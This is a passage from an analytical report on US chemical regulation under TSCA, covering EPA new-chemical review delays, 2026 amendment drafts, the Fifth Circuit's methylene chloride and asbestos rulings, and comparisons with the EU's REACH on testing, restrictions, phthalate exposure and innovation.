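One of his clients had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient, and the EPA's only concern was its effect on aquatic life. Using the agency's own worst-case models, the client calculated that a known processing site would exceed the level of concern only if it handled seven times the ingredient's annual production, and a small unknown site only if it repackaged four times the annual production. Both amounts were more than the whole US laundry detergent market would need. The EPA restricted the ingredient anyway, because it could not be confident that nobody would ever exceed the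 level.

Such an order can hurt sales even if it only requires what the company already does. Customers must keep records proving that they comply, and Engler says missing records can lead to a fine of nearly $50,000 a day, even if no one was harmed. Many customers choose an older chemical without this paperwork instead. Engler also says companies now avoid testing because good results neither shorten the review nor prevent the restriction, unless they show low hazard. If he is right, the law has given companies a new reason not to produce data, although Congress passed it partly to obtain more.

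The EPA can defend its restrictions on new chemicals against the charge that it worries about imaginary uses. Once a new chemical joins the inventory, any company can generally make it for any purpose without telling the agency. The orders, and the matching rules that extend their limits to other companies, keep a chemical close to the uses that officials assessed. That is a strong reason for some restriction, but it does not explain why the agency would treat a use requiring seven times the total supply as foreseeable.

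Freedhoff mainly blames a lack of resources. Early in the Biden administration, she told Congress that the new-chemicals program had about half the resources it needed, and she said in 2026 that this remained largely true. GAO reported that the EPA gave the same explanation, but GAO itself criticized the agency's management. The EPA had assessed its skills gaps in 2021 and set hiring targets, but by the time of GAO's 2023 report, the assessment was out of date and the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff. A later draft plan to speed up new-chemical reviews did not identify the resources it would need, according to GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*.

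Missing data also cause some of the delay. Woodruff, another witness at the 2025 hearing, said reviews often stall because companies need to submit more information. Engler accepts that poor submissions and late additions slow some reviews, but says well-documented notices also wait in the queue. In December 2024 the EPA began to require fuller submissions, which should make it easier to tell how much of the delay incomplete notices caused.

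Engler's table partly supports each side. He cites it to show that extra money in fiscal year 2023 made no substantial difference, but determinations rose more than 40 percent, from 101 in 2023 to 144 in 2024. They fell to 89 in 2025, when many experienced officials left. The 2024 total was still far below the 2020 total, so the extra money did not restore the earlier pace.

The strict reading of the law does not explain the slowdown by itself either. In 2017 the EPA restricted 88 percent of new chemicals, about the same share as in 2025, but made more than three times as many determinations. Some of the notices it decided in 2017 had probably been waiting since 2016, but the gap is large. The most plausible explanation is that the law, as the EPA reads it, requires an individually negotiated order for almost every chemical, and the agency has too few people to negotiate those orders in 90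 days. Clearer wording would reduce the number of orders, and more staff would shorten the wait for each one.

### Staff and fees

The part of the chemicals office that administers TSCA had roughly 360 people at the end of the Biden administration and about 40 fewer by March 2026, according to Freedhoff. The losses included the office's most senior career official and eight of its 16 division directors. The EPA legal group that supports chemical and pesticide work lost about a third of its attorneys. The EPA had asked for 451.8 full-time positions for the TSCA program in its 2025 budget request, Manufacturing Dive reported.

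National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) says that the chemicals office gained positions when the EPA broke up its research branch, and the agency's inspector general confirms that some researchers moved there to help with the backlog. Accounts of a shrinking office can still be true, because the office also handles pesticides and a new position does not necessarily add an experienced reviewer. The backlog of new chemicals fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

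The fee system also makes delay expensive for the EPA. The agency earns far more in fees from evaluations of existing chemicals than from any other activity, but it can charge for an evaluation only after publishing the final scope. When it falls behind on scopes, it waits longer for money that could pay for staff. Fees cover only part of the program's cost, so Congress has to fund the rest each year.

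### The drafts of 2026

The fee authority was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and industry groups saw its renewal as a chance to amend the rest of the Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft in January, and the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee followed in February. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) explains that the House draft would make several material changes to section 6, including giving the EPA more explicit directions on how to evaluate existing chemicals and manage the risks it finds. The Senate draft was more modest and mainly concerned new chemicals.

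The most important change to the burden of proof was a few words in the Senate draft. The EPA can now restrict a new chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. Under the draft, it would have to find that the chemical is "more likely than not to present" one, the standard a plaintiff must meet in an ordinary civil case.

Suppose the EPA reviews 100 new chemicals, each with a 30 percent chance of posing an unreasonable risk. About 30 are dangerous, but nobody knows which. The current wording lets the EPA restrict all 100, including about 70 that don't need it, while the draft wording would let it restrict none, because none is more likely than not to pose such a risk. More evidence would separate the dangerous chemicals from the rest, but Freedhoff warned that the EPA might not be able to demand it unless it was already sure that a chemical was more likely than not to be dangerous. That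 would bring back the circular problem of the 1976 Act and extend it to new chemicals, which had largely avoided it.

The wording of the finding that lets a chemical through matters in the same way. If the EPA had to find that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, even a 5 percent doubt would keep it off the market, and the company would bear almost all the uncertainty. The current wording, "is not likely to present", allows some doubt and shifts part of the uncertainty to the people exposed. Engler complains that the EPA applies the current wording as if it were the stricter one. He says Congress considered and rejected a stricter standard in 2016, and he wants Congress to state that the agency need not be certain that no harm will ever occur.

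Congress could do that without adopting the "more likely than not" test. It could, for example, exclude uses that would require more of a chemical than anyone makes, and keep "may present" for chemicals that nobody has tested. This would address the case of the laundry ingredient but would not satisfy companies that object to restrictions on any chemical with a moderate hazard.

Other parts of the Senate draft would have shifted the burden of proof less visibly. The EPA might have had to assume that if one company controls exposure effectively, every later user will too. Some chemicals could have skipped review by counting as equivalent to ones already on the inventory, most of which had never had a safety review. A "Stewardship Pathway" would have let certain chemicals onto the market before the EPA finished reviewing even their intended uses. These chemicals would not have joined the inventory,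 however, so any other use would still have needed a review. The draft left blanks for the length of each review and did not make clear whether a chemical could go on sale when the time ran out. If it could, the default for new chemicals would have returned to what it was before 2016.

Freedhoff also thought the draft would slow the EPA down, because it required numerous new programs, rules and guidance documents, generally within a year, and the people reviewing chemicals would have to produce them. She supported some of its ideas, including standard methods for groups of similar chemicals, which the EPA had already used to speed up reviews. *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* (Borst, 2026) reports that senators of both parties at the March hearing largely agreed that the draft needed more work.

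### After the midterm elections

The fee authority was due to lapse on September 30, but on September 2 President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended it to December 11, 2026, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. With the elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments to the rest of TSCA.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. The outgoing Congress could still renew the fees, partly because they bring in revenue, but it is unlikely to change the Act's key terms at the same time. In the next Congress, any larger amendment will need support from both parties, and President Trump can veto it.

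The EPA can change some of the same things without Congress. On November 4 it sent the White House a final rule on how it evaluates existing chemicals, according to Legal 500's *Recent Federal Developments For November 2026* (2026). Under a policy the agency adopted in 2024, it makes a single risk finding for each chemical as a whole. As proposed in September 2025, the rule would replace that with a separate finding for each condition of use, meaning each way people make, use or dispose of the chemical. It would also set out how the EPA accounts for gloves, respirators and other workplace protection when it judges risk.

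If the EPA made a separate risk finding for each use of a solvent, a safe use could continue without the stigma of a finding against the whole chemical. But the EPA would have to prove unreasonable risk for each use, and a worker exposed to the solvent in two jobs could have a total exposure that neither finding reflects. How the EPA treats protective equipment could matter even more. If the agency assumes that every worker wears a respirator, it may find no unreasonable risk and so have no power to require respirators.

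## The US court rulings of 2026 on methylene chloride and asbestos

The Fifth Circuit ruled on separate findings and protective equipment before the EPA had finished its own rule on them. On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, three judges unanimously struck down the agency's 2024 restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride. The decision was the first appellate ruling on a risk-management rule issued under the 2016 amendments, according to the National Law Review. The same court had overturned the asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress wrote the amendments partly to free the EPA from that decision.

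### How the EPA came to ban most uses

Methylene chloride is a volatile liquid that companies and householders have long used, often to strip paint. It can cause cancer and harm the liver and nervous system, and breathing a lot of it at once can kill. In 2019 the EPA restricted its use in consumer paint strippers. The Second Circuit upheld that rule in 2021, finding that banning distribution through retailers was a reasonable way to remove the risk to consumers.

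The EPA evaluated the other uses in 2020. It considered 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). It judged each use separately and assumed that workers wore adequate protective equipment. In 2022, under President Biden, the agency replaced these findings with a single finding for the whole chemical and stopped assuming that workers were protected.

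The 2024 rule phased out all but 13 uses. For those 13, it set strict exposure limits of 16 parts per million (ppm) for short exposures and 2 ppm for long-term exposure. The EPA justified the bans by assuming that the other users could not meet such limits.

Industry and environmental groups both sued over the EPA's methylene chloride rule. Lotshaw (2024), in *Trade Group, Enviros Clash Over EPA Methylene Chloride Rule*, reports that the American Chemistry Council accused the agency of banning most uses for no valid reason, while the Sierra Club said the rule did not go far enough. In a brief published by the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2025), a group of states defended the rule, citing the solvent's severe health risks and arguing that the EPA was right to judge the chemical as a whole.

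The EPA's new leadership under President Trump at first defended the rule too. But in May 2025, three weeks before the hearing, the agency told the court that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not defend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). These were probably the single finding and the treatment of protective equipment, both of which it proposed to revise that September. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, could not take over the defence because the judges had twice refused to let it join the case (Borst, *Court tosses union’s bid to defend rule on deadly solvent*, 2024).

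### A separate finding for each use

The EPA argued that section 6 of TSCA was ambiguous enough to allow one finding for a whole chemical. Judge Edith Jones, who wrote the opinion, held that the text clearly requires a finding for each condition of use. She added that the agency had not adequately explained why it abandoned its earlier practice.

Under the single finding, the EPA could restrict a use that its own analysis had not shown to be dangerous. In 2020, it had found no unreasonable risk from six of the 53 uses. The objection to restricting those six is strong, but it does not apply to the other 47, which the EPA had found unreasonably risky even when it assumed that workers wore adequate equipment. If the EPA repeated its 2020 analysis, it could meet the court's first two requirements and still find most uses unreasonably risky. The court's criticism of the health evidence is therefore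 the larger obstacle to a new rule.

### Protective equipment

The judges called protective equipment "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of using methylene chloride, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. They reasoned that the EPA has to consider how intense people's exposure is, that equipment reduces it, and that OSHA's workplace rules make wearing the equipment foreseeable. Companies had submitted evidence that their workers wore it, and the EPA could not disregard that evidence.

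This holding depends on evidence in the record, so it is narrower than a rule that the EPA must assume every worker wears a respirator. The 1991 ruling on dangerous substitutes also depended on evidence in the record.

A worker's exposure depends heavily on how consistently they wear the equipment. If the air in a workshop contains 40 ppm of the solvent and a respirator lets through one twenty-fifth of it, a worker who never takes the respirator off breathes 1.6 ppm, within the EPA's long-term limit. A worker who takes it off for a tenth of the shift breathes an average of about 5.4 ppm, nearly three times the limit. Evidence that an employer supplies respirators, or that most workers usually wear them, would not show which of these exposures is typical.

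### What makes a risk unreasonable

The judges next held that the EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable. They wrote that TSCA does not authorize "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle", and that an unreasonable risk standard must allow some risk to people who use or come into contact with the solvent.

The judges examined how the EPA had chosen its two limits. The 16 ppm limit rested on a single study of twelve people and on a "precursor", an early change in the body that may come before an adverse effect. The EPA had not sufficiently explained why it set other studies aside. The 2 ppm limit rested on one study of rats, although three studies of exposed people appeared to undermine the agency's conclusions about liver damage. The judges accepted that the human studies might have had limitations but held that the EPA could not exclude them completely.

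The EPA had also applied safety margins that the judges considered unrealistic. Regulators use these margins because some people are more sensitive than the subjects of a study, and rats may react differently from humans. If an effect first appears at 160 ppm, a tenfold margin gives a limit of 16 ppm. Basing a limit on a precursor and then adding a large margin combines two cautious assumptions.

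The judges had good reason to require the EPA to address the human studies. Their objection to precursors of disease is weaker, because a regulator that waits for evidence of the disease itself will often act too late to prevent it. Small studies of workers can also miss real effects, so finding no liver damage does not prove that methylene chloride is safe for the liver.

The judges also pointed out that OSHA's limit for short exposures is 125 ppm, nearly eight times the EPA's. But OSHA has to set limits that employers can feasibly meet, so its limits partly reflect cost. Judging the EPA's limits against them can indirectly bring cost back into a decision from which Congress excluded it in 2016.

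### Who decides what "unreasonable" means

The EPA asked the court to defer to its technical expertise. The judges replied that unreasonable risk is "not a factual finding but a prudential baseline set by the statute". They relied on *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges must interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

Suppose the EPA estimates that one use of a solvent will give cancer to one in 10,000 workers. The estimate is a scientific matter, but on this view, whether that risk is too high depends on what Congress meant by "unreasonable risk." Because the Act doesn't define the term, judges have little to guide them except comparisons with other rules.

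In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, as hazardous substances under the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, calls the opinion an "unqualified affirmation" of the agency's power to act under uncertainty. The two decisions are compatible because the Fifth Circuit distinguished TSCA from laws that incorporate a precautionary principle. The EPA therefore has more freedom to act on incomplete evidence under some statutes than under others.

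### When the EPA may ban a use

The judges also considered the ban itself, although they did not need to after rejecting the finding of risk. The amended Act tells the EPA to restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, which the judges read as both a minimum and a maximum. National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision*, an analysis by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, gives the example that if a workplace safety plan would protect workers sufficiently, the EPA could require the plan but could not also ban the chemical because of the same risk to workers.

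The EPA had argued that bans were necessary because it was uncertain whether companies could meet the new limits. The judges found no support for this in the record. They also found that the agency had not meaningfully considered whether users of methylene chloride had feasible alternatives. They criticized its "aggressive decision" to prohibit most uses instead of keeping OSHA's standard or modestly revising it.

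The bans depended heavily on the strict limits. A workshop that could not meet a limit of 2 ppm for the solvent might meet one of 15 ppm, so a higher limit would have given the EPA less reason to ban the use. If the agency now sets higher limits, it will have to show again which users cannot meet them.

### The Sierra Club's case

The Sierra Club lost on every point. It argued that the EPA should have fully assessed the solvent's risks to people who live beside factories and breathe its vapor or drink contaminated water. The agency had done only a preliminary screening, which found that the rule and other laws dealt with most of the risk. The judges held that the EPA may leave out a route of exposure "when the science or methodology is not developed". They also rejected a claim about people whose genes make them more susceptible to cancer from the solvent. The group lacked standing, a sufficient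 legal stake in the outcome, to raise damage to the ozone layer.

The rulings therefore excused the EPA from assessing factory neighbors' exposure because the science was undeveloped, but counted scientific uncertainty against the agency's limits for workers. Each conclusion has some basis in the Act, which sets deadlines for evaluations and requires substantial evidence for restrictions. Together, they mean that gaps in the evidence usually make it easier for a chemical to stay on sale.

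Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that the American Chemistry Council said the ruling confirmed that TSCA was "not a zero-risk statute". It also reports the response of Liz Hitchcock of the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, who said that Congress had amended TSCA so that the EPA could finally remove such chemicals from homes and workplaces, and that mothers whose sons had died from the solvent had fought for the ban.

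### The rulings of 1991 and 2026 compared

| Question | Asbestos ruling, 1991 | Act after 2016 | Methylene chloride ruling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the EPA justify? | The ban on each product | A finding of risk under the conditions of use | A finding of risk for each use |
| Do workplace protections count? | Yes, assuming reasonable enforcement | The EPA must consider the intensity of exposure | Yes, if evidence shows that workers use them |
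| Does cost help decide whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No | No, but the judges compared the limits with OSHA's |
| Who decides what is unreasonable? | The EPA, subject to close review of its costs and benefits | The EPA makes the finding, but the term is undefined | Judges interpret the term themselves |
| What must the EPA show before a ban? | That each milder measure would fail | No "least burdensome" test, but costs still matter | That a ban is necessary |
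| What about substitutes? | The EPA must weigh their dangers if opponents produce credible evidence | The EPA must consider whether feasible ones will be available | The EPA must consider them meaningfully |

Congress's repeal of the "least burdensome" test still stands, and cost is still excluded, at least formally, from the initial finding of risk. But the agency must now explain why an exposure limit would not be enough. This requirement is close to the mild reading that Elliott, the agency's former general counsel, gave the 1991 decision, and a careful agency could meet it. Later courts may also give this part of the opinion less weight, because the judges said it was unnecessary to the result.

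The 2026 ruling makes the first stage harder for the EPA than it was in 1991. In 1991, the judges upheld the agency's view that all types of asbestos fiber were similarly dangerous and objected mainly to how it handled costs and alternatives, but the 2026 judges rejected the health assessment itself. The EPA could pass such a review if it had decades of studies of worker deaths, but for most chemicals it has only a few small or conflicting studies.

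Some critics think the Fifth Circuit began restoring the old law before 2026. In 2024 it held that the EPA could not treat a forty-year-old manufacturing process as a "new" use just because the agency had recently discovered its risks. *Inhance Technologies v. EPA*, a law review article named after that case, argues that the court overemphasized cost under section 6, contrary to what Congress intended in 2016. This criticism is weaker for the judges' views on methylene chloride bans, because the amended section 6 tells the EPA to consider costs when it chooses a restriction.

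The ruling also gives companies a reason to test their chemicals. Bergeson & Campbell advises them to develop data earlier and submit it in time, because the EPA can no longer dismiss it without a robust justification. That should add to the available evidence, but companies will gain most by submitting favorable results, and they still have an incentive not to study alarming questions.

A future administration could reverse the EPA's change of policy by itself, but not the court's ruling. The judges said the Act clearly requires separate findings, so a return to whole-chemical findings would probably take a new law, a Supreme Court decision or a favorable ruling from another court.

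### The asbestos ban survives on standing

The Fifth Circuit also considered the EPA's 2024 ban on chrysotile asbestos, which industry groups said went too far and unions and health groups said did not go far enough. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *2025 ADAO Part 1 ADAO Reply Brief Filed* (2025) argued that the rule left out other asbestos fibers and discontinued uses that might resume, and gave chlorine plants too long to convert.

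The judges showed little interest in these arguments at the hearing on June 1, 2026. "We need some standing," Judge Edith Brown Clement said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026). To have standing to sue on its members' behalf, an association has to show that at least one of them had a sufficient stake when it filed the case. Eight days after the hearing, the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization asked permission to submit four sworn declarations. Its *2026 ADAO Motion to File Standing with Declarations* (2026) notes that the industry groups and the steelworkers' union did not object, but the EPA did.

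On November 19 a different panel dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The National Law Review explains that challengers must show their stake in the case by pointing to specific facts in the agency's record or submitting evidence with their opening briefs. The trade associations thought their stake was obvious, but the judges answered, "We require evidence," and refused to consider the late declarations. They held that the unions and advocacy groups had described only a general increase in the risk of exposure, which was not concrete or imminent enough.

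The asbestos ban therefore stands, although the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins had noted that both cases partly concerned interpretations of the Act that the EPA planned to abandon. The ban might well have been vulnerable if one chlorine producer had filed a declaration in time. A new lawsuit against the same rule would probably come too late, because the Act gives challengers only 60 days after a rule is issued. The EPA can still amend the ban, though in 2025 it dropped a plan to reconsider it.

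### The decaBDE case

Health advocates can also win under the substantial evidence standard. In *Yurok Tribe v. EPA*, they argued that the decaBDE rule protected people too little, and the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back to the EPA.

The case arose under section 6(h), under which the EPA must reduce exposure to certain persistent chemicals as far as practicable and need not complete a full risk evaluation first. The agency therefore had to justify leaving exposure in place, while in the methylene chloride case it had to justify removing it. This difference helps explain why the Ninth Circuit faulted the EPA for an omission while the Fifth Circuit excused one.

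### Appeals and pending cases

According to the National Law Review, the parties to *East Fork* had until October 30 to ask the Fifth Circuit for a rehearing and have until December 14 to petition the Supreme Court. The EPA has little reason to seek further review over positions it had already stopped defending, though it may object to the judges' treatment of its science. Reconsidering the methylene chloride rule will probably take several years.

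Three other solvent rules from 2024 are still in court:

| Solvent | Case | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perchloroethylene | *FabriClean Supply v. EPA*, Fifth Circuit | On hold |
| Trichloroethylene | *American Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Third Circuit | EPA has asked for a pause until December 31 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | *Olin Corp. v. EPA*, Eighth Circuit | On hold while the EPA considers amending the rule |

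The Fifth Circuit panel hearing the perchloroethylene case has to follow *East Fork*, because one panel cannot overrule another. The Third and Eighth Circuits can disagree, and a conflict between circuits would make Supreme Court review more likely. In the trichloroethylene case, a coalition of states led by the New York Attorney General's Office (2026) has filed a brief supporting the parties that joined on the EPA's side. The EPA told the Third Circuit that it needs time to decide how to account for *East Fork*, so those parties may have to defend the rule without the agency.

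## The two systems compared on the evidence

Companies have more duties under REACH than under US law, even after Congress amended TSCA in 2016. Botos, Graham and Illés (2019), in *Industrial chemical regulation in the European Union and the United States*, compared the two laws on points such as who must produce safety data, and found that Congress had not adopted REACH's key principles. But a stricter law does not necessarily make people safer, and few studies measure the same result in both the EU and the US. There is some evidence on test data, restrictions, people's exposure and the number of new chemicals.

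### Basic test data

The clearest comparison concerns new chemicals before REACH. Only about 15 percent of US premanufacture notices included health data. Denison's *Raising the bar for chemical safety will spur, not stifle, innovation*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, reports that 5 percent included data on harm to wildlife. In Europe, a base set of tests was compulsory from one tonne a year, and the figures in *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (Nordbeck and Faust, 2002) indicate that about 70 percent of new substances reached that volume.

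The US figure somewhat overstates the gap. Denison says that half or more of the chemicals the EPA reviewed never went on sale, and companies had little reason to test a chemical they had no firm plan to make. But even if every notice with health data was for a chemical that reached the market, only about 30 percent of marketed chemicals would have had such data.

Surveys in the late 1990s found full basic data for only a small share of existing high-volume chemicals in both the US and the EU. After REACH, *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* drew on data that companies had registered by 2014. The voluntary US program had covered about 2,200 chemicals.

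The difference is smaller for the most heavily used chemicals. The German agencies that screened the main REACH dossiers above 1,000 tonnes found about 1,800, fewer than the American companies had sponsored, and more than half lacked something the law required. REACH's advantage at that volume is that it requires longer and more expensive tests. Its advantage is much greater at lower volumes, because the US program did not cover those chemicals at all. Nobody appears to have repeated the 1990s surveys in both the US and the EU with a single list of tests, which would be the best way to measure the current difference.

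### How many hazardous chemicals each side restricts

Counts of restricted chemicals seem to favor Europe by a wide margin. The International Risk Governance Council's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), first written for the European Parliament, reports that the EU had restricted more than 64 substances under REACH, most of them still legal in the United States, and had banned 1,378 chemicals from cosmetics, compared with 11 in the United States. The EPA restricted five substances under section 6 of TSCA in forty years.

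These counts are not directly comparable. The REACH total includes restrictions that the EU had adopted under an older directive and carried over, and the cosmetics figures come from separate laws. *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation* (Adelman, 2010) cites a count of 1,134 chemicals regulated under five major US federal statutes, of which TSCA is only one. Counting also gives a ban on a widely used solvent the same weight as a ban on an ingredient that no company wanted to use.

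IRGC describes research that, rather than relying on famous examples, drew a random sample from all US and European risk regulations since 1970 and scored how precautionary each side had been. After 1990, the resulting index moved toward greater relative precaution in Europe by less than 6 percent. That is good evidence against the idea that Europeans regulate every risk more strictly. It is much weaker evidence about industrial chemicals, because the sample covered risks of every kind, and IRGC itself names toxic chemicals as an area where Europe is more precautionary.

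Europe before REACH is a better test of how much the burden of proof matters. European authorities then also had to justify restrictions on existing substances and had little power to demand data. By the end of 2001, after eight years, only 11 substances had completed the whole assessment procedure, according to Nordbeck and Faust. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* reports that the EPA reviewed about 1,200 existing chemicals in its first 15 years under TSCA, out of 16,000 that it thought might be of concern. At that pace, reviewing all 16,000 would have taken 200 years. The two governments had different courts and political cultures but made similarly slow progress, which suggests that the rule they shared was a large part of the problem.

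It is harder to say which side has been faster since. The European auditors' figures add up to about eleven years for a PFAS, including the assessment of its hazards, while the EPA took more than seven years to evaluate and ban chrysotile. These periods start at different points, and a chemical that the EPA chooses for evaluation has usually been under suspicion for a long time. No study appears to follow the same chemicals through both systems from a common start, such as the first published evidence of harm.

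### Phthalates in urine

Surveys of blood and urine are better evidence of whether the laws protect people, because they measure how much of a chemical has entered the body. The most useful data are on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, some of which harm reproduction. The body breaks phthalates down and excretes the metabolites in urine, so a laboratory can estimate recent exposure from a sample.

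In the United States, exposure to the phthalate DEHP fell by 67 percent between 2005–06 and 2011–12, according to *A Review of Biomonitoring of Phthalate Exposures*. *Exposure to Phthalates in European Children, Adolescents and Adults since 2005* reports that in German children aged three to five, the average concentration of the metabolite of another phthalate, BBzP, fell from 21.8 micrograms per litre in 2005 to 3.9 in samples taken between 2014 and 2017, a drop of 82 percent. The average annual decline was about 17 percent for Americans and between 13 and 17 percent for the German children.

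The similar pace proves little because the figures cover different chemicals, ages and years. The units can also differ, since some surveys report micrograms per litre of urine, while others divide by creatinine, a waste product that shows how dilute the sample is.

REACH required authorisation for DEHP, BBzP and two other phthalates only from 2015, according to *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data*. The American fall was over by then, and the EPA had not restricted phthalates under section 6, so neither the authorisation requirement taking effect nor a section 6 restriction can explain it. Much of the German fall may also have come before 2015, because the EU had already banned several phthalates from toys and cosmetics. Companies could have dropped them early because they expected the authorisation requirement, so REACH may have had an effect before the requirement applied.

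Tranfo, Caporossi and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Trends of Urinary Phthalate Concentrations in Two Populations*, set out to measure the effect of authorisation. They tested 157 volunteers in 2011 and another 171 in 2016. A before-and-after study like this needs a comparison group, because if DEHP had been falling everywhere, the 2016 volunteers would have had less of it regardless of what the EU did.

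Americans over the same years are the obvious comparison group. Suppose that levels of a metabolite fell by 60 percent in Europe after a restriction and by 45 percent in the United States, which had no restriction. The difference of 15 percentage points would be a first estimate of the restriction's effect. It would be too low if manufacturers had responded to the restriction by changing the products they sold in both places.

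A fall in exposure to one phthalate may also hide a rise in exposure to another. *Temporal Trends in Phthalate Exposures* (Zota, Calafat and Woodruff, 2014) tracked 11 metabolites in 11,071 Americans between 2001 and 2010, because manufacturers were replacing DEHP, BBzP and a third phthalate with substitutes that included other phthalates. A comparison of the two laws would therefore have to include the replacements, and even then it would measure only exposure and would not show how many illnesses either law had prevented.

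### New chemicals and innovation

Critics of compulsory testing argue that it discourages companies from inventing chemicals. Nordbeck and Faust discuss the most detailed attempt to check this, by Fleischer and colleagues (2000), who compared Europe, Japan and the United States. American companies got better financial results and more patents for their research spending, but the researchers could not show statistically that the rules on new chemicals were the reason. Counts of innovations in companies' annual reports showed no significant difference.

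Companies notified an average of 425 new chemicals a year in the United States, 154 in Japan and 143 in the EU. Europe required test data and the United States did not, which seems to explain why the US figure was about three times the EU's.

But the US and European notification rates had converged by 1999. European companies notified hardly more than a dozen new substances a year at first, partly because the scheme was new. From 1996 they notified more than 300 a year, while the US figure had been declining since its peak of about 1,000 in 1988. Europe had also started with a much larger inventory of existing substances, so its companies had more chemicals they could use without notifying.

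The ratio also depends on what counts as a new chemical. Charlie Auer, a former head of the EPA's toxics office who became an industry consultant, debated this with Denison in 2010. He said that polymers made up about 55 percent of US notices, whereas the EU generally did not count them. Fleischer's team had removed only 25 percent. On the other side, Auer pointed out that the usual US total left out more than 8,800 low-volume chemicals that the EPA had approved under an exemption. Applying his corrections gives these results:

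| What is counted | United States | EU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 25 percent removed for polymers | 425 | 143 | 3.0 |
| Yearly average, 55 percent removed for polymers | about 255 | 143 | 1.8 |
| Total before REACH, polymers included | about 20,000 | about 4,000 | 5.0 |
| Total, polymers removed | about 9,000 | about 4,000 | 2.3 |
| Total, polymers removed and low-volume exemptions added | almost 18,000 | about 4,000 | 4.5 |

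The United States is ahead in every row, so testing probably did reduce the number of new chemicals in Europe. The size of the effect is unknown, because the last row counts approved exemptions whether or not companies went on to make the chemical. Interviews with German companies in the early 1990s, summarized by Nordbeck and Faust, found that some had moved research abroad or worked with existing substances to avoid notification. The interviewers thought regulation was usually one of several reasons and seldom the main one.

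More recent figures suggest the opposite. Companies filed an average of 361 REACH registrations a year for new substances from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, companies told the EPA that they had started making or importing only 42 new chemicals. Several companies may register the same substance under REACH, but even with three registrations for each, there would still have been about 120 new substances a year. The US figure probably leaves out chemicals made under exemptions.

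Europe still requires test data and the United States still has no standard set of required tests, so testing cannot explain the reversal. Delay may explain it. Under REACH, a company knows which tests it has to run and can usually sell three weeks after filing. In the United States, it may wait more than a year without knowing what restrictions the EPA will impose. Belton also notes in *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* that the EPA raised its fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 for the largest companies. Even the higher fee is small compared with the cost of a base set of tests, so fees are unlikely to be the main deterrent for those companies.

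Neither set of numbers measures how good the new chemicals were. Auer believed, based on his years at the EPA, that they were generally safer than the ones they replaced. Denison replied that tests in Europe had found most new chemicals to be dangerous in some way. Both could be right, since a mildly irritating chemical may replace one that causes cancer. Nordbeck and Faust sensibly object that counting new substances treats each one as progress, although the rules are meant to stop some of them.

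Most new chemicals also remain minor products. Joseph Guth, a patent lawyer, estimated that about 92 percent of the 3,000 or so highest-volume chemicals in the United States were already on the market in 1976. By his estimate, only about 250 new chemicals had joined that group after three decades without compulsory testing.

### Why the two markets are hard to compare

In the United States, the EPA shares control of chemicals with state governments and the courts. Botos and colleagues found that US law overrides the rules of lower levels of government less than REACH does, and that US injury law punishes companies' mistakes more severely than Europe's. The Independent Institute, a free-market research group, argues that state lists of "chemicals of concern" bring American practice closer to Europe's. These lists often require only reporting, but manufacturers tend to avoid the listed chemicals.

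Lawsuits may work in the same direction. IRGC says companies had a strong reason to monitor their chemicals because victims could sue them even if they had obeyed the EPA's rules. But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, as Wagner explains, so it probably does more to encourage care with known dangers than research into unknown ones.

Many chemical companies also sell in both markets. A DuPont spokesperson said in 2008 that the company was applying REACH as a global program, according to Denison. If others did the same, some of REACH's benefits went to Americans, and a comparison between the two populations would not show them. But IRGC found no general pattern in how companies respond to two standards. Some make a product for each market, some make everything to the stricter standard, and some stop selling the product.

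The opposite could happen too. *Chemicals Policy Gap* (Brown 2009) reports a warning that the United States could become a market for hazardous chemicals banned in Europe. IRGC's count suggests that many of these chemicals remained legal in the United States, but this is not evidence that sales moved there.

American researchers and regulators can also use data that companies produced to comply with European law. *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe* combined an EPA database with a search of ECHA's records for 138 PFAS. It found toxicity information for 68 of them, with 815 references. *Characterization of medical device constituents* used the REACH database because other public databases often had no toxicity data on the chemicals that can leach from medical devices.

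US state laws, lawsuits, global product lines and borrowed data all tend to make the US and the EU look more alike, so a small difference in exposure would not prove that REACH had achieved little. EU laws on toys and cosmetics can make REACH look more effective than it is, as with phthalates.

### Sachs, Sunstein and the charge of paralysis

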